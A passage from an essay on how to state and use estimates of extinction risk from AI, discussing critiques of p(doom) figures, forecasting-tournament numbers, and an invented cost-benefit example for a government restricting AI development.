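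The usual reply is that people who make decisions about AI rely on such estimates whether or not they state them. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, applies this argument to Narayanan and Kapoor. They think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, so they must have some idea how large the increase would be. They also recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates, so they must have some range in mind. One of their readers similarly argued that if the estimates are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they can't show that restrictions are unnecessary either.

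Using numbers also makes it possible to find mistakes that a word like "negligible" would hide, as an example in the Metaculus reply happens to show. In the example, a skeptic puts the extinction risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after a huge cyberattack that used AI, which the skeptic gives a 1% chance of happening. By conservation of expected evidence, the skeptic's present estimate should be at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated figure.

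In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety. If they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is 0.1% of everyone now alive, so the figure assumes a cut of 0.1 percentage points. Cutting a 10% risk by 0.1% of its value, to 9.99%, would save only about 800,000. The figure also depends on the horizon, because an extinction in 2150 would kill hardly anyone who is alive today.

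An invented example shows how much the horizon can matter to a government. A country of 340 million people is considering a law that costs $100 billion and would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. If the government counts each death as a loss of $10 million, losing the whole population would cost $3,400 trillion. The law is then worth its cost if the risk it acts on is above about 0.03%. (This ignores other countries, future generations and any discount for later deaths.)

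The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. On these figures, the law is a waste of money if its effect ends in 2030, roughly breaks even if the effect lasts until 2050, and is well worth the cost if the effect lasts until 2100. Anyone who votes against a lasting law is acting as if the risk is below 0.03% or the law wouldn't work.

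The example also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor are nervous. With so many lives at stake, even a small probability can justify a very expensive law, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of a hundred can reverse the decision. Their preferred policies avoid this problem if they are worth having even at zero risk, as better security for hospitals and power grids might be. But those policies don't help a government decide on a costly restriction whose main benefit is a lower risk of extinction, and the reply is right about such decisions. Still, refusing the law only implies that the risk is below some threshold, so a government can often decide without choosing between 1% and 10%.

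Stating the horizon and outcome would answer the part of the criticism about confusion. It would have prevented some of the misquotations, though not Shendruk's, since Hubinger did give a period. It would also explain some of the spread in estimates that critics treat as proof that people make the numbers up. Shendruk's table lists Amodei's 10–25% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "more than 95%" as chances of extinction, with no dates, though at least Amodei's 25% was for a vaguer outcome.

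Asking all forecasters about the same outcome and dates would do little to make up for the lack of evidence. The 2022 tournament did this, and the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%. It also wouldn't stop people from treating a guess as a measurement because of who made it. To prevent that, forecasters would have to give their reasons and a range along with the number.

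Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a single p(doom) doesn't measure how much a policy would change the risk, which a government needs to know. Adding a date doesn't fix this. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, so the chance of extinction might be low, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. For AI, a forecaster would have to give two estimates for the same outcome and period, one with the policy and one without it.
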